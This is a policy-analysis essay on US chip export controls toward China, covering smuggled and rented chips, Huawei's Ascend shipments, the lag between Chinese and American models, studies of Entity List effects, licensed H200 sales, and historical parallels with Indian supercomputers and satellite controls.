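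Chinese developers also use smuggled and rented chips, so the controls look weaker than the same rules would be with good enforcement. Stockpiling also delays the controls' effect. Chinese companies bought roughly 230 immersion scanners from ASML between 2023 and 2025, and those machines will keep making chips for years whatever the Dutch government now forbids.

### Chinese computing power and Huawei's chips

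Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025 and 3 per cent of the world's. On those figures, China had about 9 per cent of the world total, or 6 per cent without the smuggled chips. Renting about as much computing power abroad as those chips provide would raise its share to about 12 per cent. China's share is low partly because of the controls and partly because Chinese companies spend much less on data centres than American ones.

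Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips. According to figures from the market researcher IDC, reported in Báo Mới's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*, it shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from 300,000 a year earlier, and took 28 per cent of the Chinese market. Nvidia still led with 678,000 chips and 34 per cent.

In September, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu said that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. He relied on Huawei's own data, and Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that nobody has independently verified his claim. IDC's figures contradict it for the first half of the year, though Huawei may have overtaken Nvidia since.

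Counting chips flatters Huawei, because its chips are slower. If all 572,000 had matched the Ascend 910C, which has about 80 per cent of an H100's speed, they would add up to

572,000 × 0.8 ≈ 460,000 H100-equivalents

That is fewer chips than a single American site, Colossus 2, has. The estimate is rough because Huawei sells several models. Some of the chips may also contain dies that TSMC made before it discovered where they were going, so shipments have probably grown faster than Chinese manufacturing.

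Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters but admits that supply cannot keep up with demand. ServerNews dates that version to early 2027 and the Ascend 970 to 2028. The 970 is supposed to have 288 gigabytes of memory, as much as Nvidia's Rubin chips already have in 2026. Memory is a bottleneck. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were making HBM2, an older kind of fast memory, and planned to ship HBM3 by 2026. Nvidia's H100 has used HBM3 since 2022.

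Forecasters expect Chinese suppliers to keep gaining market share. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that domestic companies would reach half of China's AI chip market in 2026. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) also expects those two companies to dominate. But market share is a poor measure of a substitute's success. If the United States banned all Nvidia chip sales to China, Huawei's share would jump while China's computing power grew more slowly.

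The timeline is clearer for Huawei's phones. TSMC stopped making the company's Kirin phone processors in 2020, and by 2021 its consumer revenue had halved to $34 billion, according to Báo Mới. In August 2023, Huawei returned with phones using new Kirin chips it had made with the Chinese foundry SMIC. In 2025 it sold nearly 47 million phones and regained first place in China. *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, repeats the company's claim to have shipped over 100 million Kirin devices since the return. Huawei therefore lost about three years and a great deal of money before it had a domestic replacement. AI chips are harder to replace because they are much larger and so more likely to contain defects.

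### The lag between Chinese and American models

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. AISI's 2026 estimate for open-weight models is similar, at four to seven months, but covers only hacking. Critics of the controls can argue that a seven-month lag is small, while supporters can reply that there might be no lag without them.

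Neither side can settle the question with these figures, because the Chinese models were developed partly on American hardware. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek developed V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800s. Other Chinese developers have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*, a recent study found numerical "fingerprints" in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips. If the method is sound, it can identify the type of chip but not whether the chip was smuggled or rented.

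Followers also have an easier task than leaders. They can read published research, train on the answers of American models and avoid experiments that others have already shown to fail. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year, so a run seven months behind the trend would cost

1 ÷ 3.5^(7/12) ≈ 0.48

or about half as much as one at the frontier. The lag can therefore look small even when the follower has far less than half of the leader's total computing power.

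The lag also doesn't measure how many people can use a model. A developer with 10,000 chips might train a model nearly as good as an American one but lack the chips to serve it to hundreds of millions of customers, or to run thousands of copies on research. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November 2026 rule on rented chips "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. He has an interest in getting the rule changed, but his company is also in a good position to know its effects.

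A better test may come in 2027. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Success would be much stronger evidence of a working substitute than any sales figure. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, failed despite help from Huawei's engineers, and returned to Nvidia. Most other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's CUDA software for training.

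### What happened to the companies

Economists have mostly studied the Entity List, because each listing has a date and similar unlisted companies can serve as a comparison. They usually compare how listed and unlisted companies changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. If sales fall by 30 per cent at listed companies and 10 per cent at similar unlisted ones, the estimated effect of listing is a fall of 20 percentage points.

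Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, find that American suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 per cent when BIS listed their Chinese customers, and the average supplier lost $857 million in market value. Suppliers' revenue and employment also fell, but their capital spending did not fall significantly. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or friendly countries. The Chinese customers found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign companies that the controls did not cover. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* finds that American suppliers' share prices fell by a similar amount, while those of the listed companies' Chinese suppliers rose by 3.48 per cent.

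It is less clear whether that cost damages American technology. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes a study that found no effect of recent controls on chip companies' innovation. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* accepts that the controls cost sales, but argues that what matters is how American companies stand against their foreign competitors. By that measure, allied cooperation is decisive. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, models a complete end to semiconductor trade with China, which goes far beyond existing controls, and estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would gain a total of $62 billion, and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion.

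*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) finds that listing cut Chinese companies' revenue by 58 per cent without significantly changing their solvency. Most listed companies survived, but the data do not show whether they moved business to new, unlisted affiliates. If many did, part of the 58 per cent fall is business that continued under another name.

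Studies disagree on whether US restrictions increase or reduce Chinese innovation. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, find that a 2007 US rule on dual-use goods for the Chinese military made affected Chinese companies do much more research. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, also find an increase after listing. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, find no increase. Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, in *Technological Decoupling?*, find fewer and worse patents, mainly because listed companies worked less with American inventors. The controls may also reduce the flow of knowledge into China, since *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that Americans filed fewer Chinese patent applications in restricted fields.

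| Study | Sample | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | US suppliers to Chinese organisations on three BIS lists | Affected and unaffected suppliers of similar size in the same industry | Share prices −2.5%; total loss of $130 billion |
| *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* | Suppliers to Entity List companies | Returns around the listing | US suppliers −2.93%; Chinese suppliers +3.48% |
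| Albertson and colleagues | Public and private Chinese companies, 2012–2024 | Listed and unlisted companies | Revenue −58%; employment −33%; assets −36% |
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese companies affected by the 2007 rule | Controlled goods and goods that narrowly escaped control | R&D spending +49.1%; patenting +41.3%; active inventors +30.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Companies on China's stock exchanges, 2017–2022 | Companies on and off the Entity List | More R&D and patent applications |
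| Hayakawa and Yang | Chinese companies, 2015–2022 | Matched companies | No increase in R&D spending or intensity |
| Cao and colleagues | Chinese companies under US restrictions | Targeted and other companies | Fewer and lower-quality patents |
| *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* | Patent applications by field | Restricted and unrestricted fields | US applications in China −12% to −40% |

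Some of the disagreement may come from what the studies measure. R&D intensity is research spending as a share of revenue. If a company's revenue falls from 100 to 42, the average drop Albertson and colleagues find, and it keeps spending 10 on research, its intensity rises from 10 to 24 per cent without any extra research. Patent counts can mislead too, because Chinese governments have rewarded companies for filing patents, including poor ones.

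The goods also differ. A company that lost access to a machine part in 2007 might have designed its own, but it could not replace an ASML scanner that way. Liu and colleagues give the best evidence that restrictions can stimulate research, because they compare goods just inside and outside the rule, which removes many other differences between companies. But more research does not guarantee a competitive product. The data in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Hayakawa and Yang end in 2022, too early to capture much of the effect of the chip controls introduced that October.

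### Have partner countries bought Chinese chips?

In the best-known deal, a Malaysian deputy minister announced in May 2025 that her country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement about a day later, and the government described the plan as a private company's project. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered thousands of its older Ascend 910Bs to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed a sale.

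Huawei's account in 2026 suggests that its AI chip exports remain small. Xu said that the company supplies a limited number of foreign customers but has no plan for large-scale exports, because it cannot meet demand in China. Countries with an urgent need may still get some chips, according to Kiến Thức. Xu did not give quantities.

This is evidence against the prediction that restrictions would quickly drive partners to Huawei, but it is not a fair test, because the AI Diffusion Rule's caps never took effect. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could break US export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A Malaysian company that also wanted Nvidia chips therefore had good reason to avoid them. If Huawei's output keeps doubling every year, Huawei will eventually have chips to export, and partners will have a real choice of supplier. They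 have already adopted Chinese open-weight models, which are free and not limited by factory capacity.

### The H200 sales to China

The January 2026 rule opened a way for Chinese companies to buy fairly advanced American chips directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume denial for such sales, but now reviews them case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily, since its TPP matches the H100's. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, and Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

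Applicants for this review must accept several conditions, besides certifying that American customers will not have to wait:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips before export.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must list remote users connected to China and certain other countries.

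BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped from abroad, so the chips must pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and eligible ones face a 25 per cent tariff there. It also presumes denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. Alibaba, for example, could get case-by-case review for H200s in Hangzhou, but its Singapore subsidiary would face a presumption of denial.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries arrived in August, but that Beijing required each company to keep most of its US allowance outside the mainland. He puts that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, more than the 75,000 reported elsewhere. Hong Kong may suit both governments as a place to keep the chips, since it lies outside the mainland but BIS treats it as part of China.

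According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, then said it had stopped shipping and gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* says this revenue covers all licensed chips of the H200's generation. Even if all of it came from H200s, at an assumed $25,000 each, that would be only 96,000 chips. So either most of the 600,000 are missing from that quarter's sales, or the estimate is too high.

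The policy remains in place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the halt that he did not expect it to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. World Journal's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變* quotes him as saying that China orders few H200s because it is building its own chip industry, which may still be many years behind.

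Beijing's behaviour complicates both sides' arguments. By the estimate above, the H200s in Hong Kong have more computing power than all the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in half a year. Beijing is accepting a delay in AI development to protect its chipmakers if it leaves them in a warehouse. Supporters of restrictions can argue that China would seek independence whatever Washington sold it, while opponents can argue that earlier bans caused this, since ServerNews links Beijing's push for domestic chips to the 2025 H20 ban. Renewed sales have not restored the dependence that supporters of wide supply hoped for.

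Direct sales also reduce what policing in partner countries can achieve. At one H100-equivalent each, the 600,000 H200s would add almost as much computing power as Epoch estimates had been smuggled by the end of 2025. If Beijing let them in, stopping a few thousand H200s in Malaysia would make little difference to China's total. Policing would still matter for Blackwell chips and for military buyers that could not get a licence.

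### Supercomputers for India

In the 1980s India wanted to buy a powerful American Cray supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials refused the sale because they feared India would use the machine to design nuclear weapons or missiles. They allowed only a less powerful Cray for weather forecasting, with restrictions on its use.

India responded by founding the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in 1988. Three years later the centre completed PARAM 8000, which divided its work among 64 small processors. India later sold some of these machines abroad, including to Russia. The refusal evidently helped start a national supercomputer programme. It did not keep India from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, though it may have slowed some of the design work.

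But the Indian substitute depended on imports. PARAM 8000's processors came from the British company Inmos, and later Indian supercomputers used American ones. PARAM Siddhi-AI, which India put into service in 2020, runs on Nvidia chips. India learned to assemble supercomputers but did not create a serious competitor to the American companies that made the parts.

Unlike India, China cannot freely buy the equivalent of the British processors, because American rules apply to TSMC and the allies restrict chipmaking machines. This makes its substitute harder to build. But China's home market took about two million AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to IDC, and Huawei can earn enough from that market to keep improving, which the small Indian programme never could.

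### Satellites and the loss of market share

American satellite makers had a similar experience with their foreign customers. In the late 1990s investigators found that, after rocket failures, American companies had given Chinese engineers advice that might have helped China improve its missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites to the State Department's list of military goods from March 1999. Even a sale to a NATO ally then needed the kind of licence used for weapons.

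A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, began offering satellites advertised as free of American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them from 2005. Industry counts differ in what they include, but they typically put the American share of the satellite market at 60 to 75 per cent in the 1990s and 25 to 50 per cent a decade later. The controls contributed to this decline, as did weaker demand after the telecoms crash of 2000 and European governments' support for their own manufacturers. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's easier rules, but kept the ban on sales to China.

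The controls hurt China at first, because its rockets lost most of their foreign customers. China began selling complete satellites to countries such as Nigeria and Venezuela. The first one it sold to Nigeria was launched in 2007 and failed the following year, and China had to replace it.

American satellite makers lost sales to companies in allied countries with products of similar quality. Nvidia faces no such competitor today, and a European or Korean company that designed a comparable chip would probably still need TSMC, whose factories American rules can reach. The satellite case is more relevant to how Washington treats partners. Most satellite buyers who had to wait for a licence were not Chinese, and neither are the banks and universities in Singapore or Brazil that want AI chips. They will accept the wait as long as Huawei has no chips to sell them.
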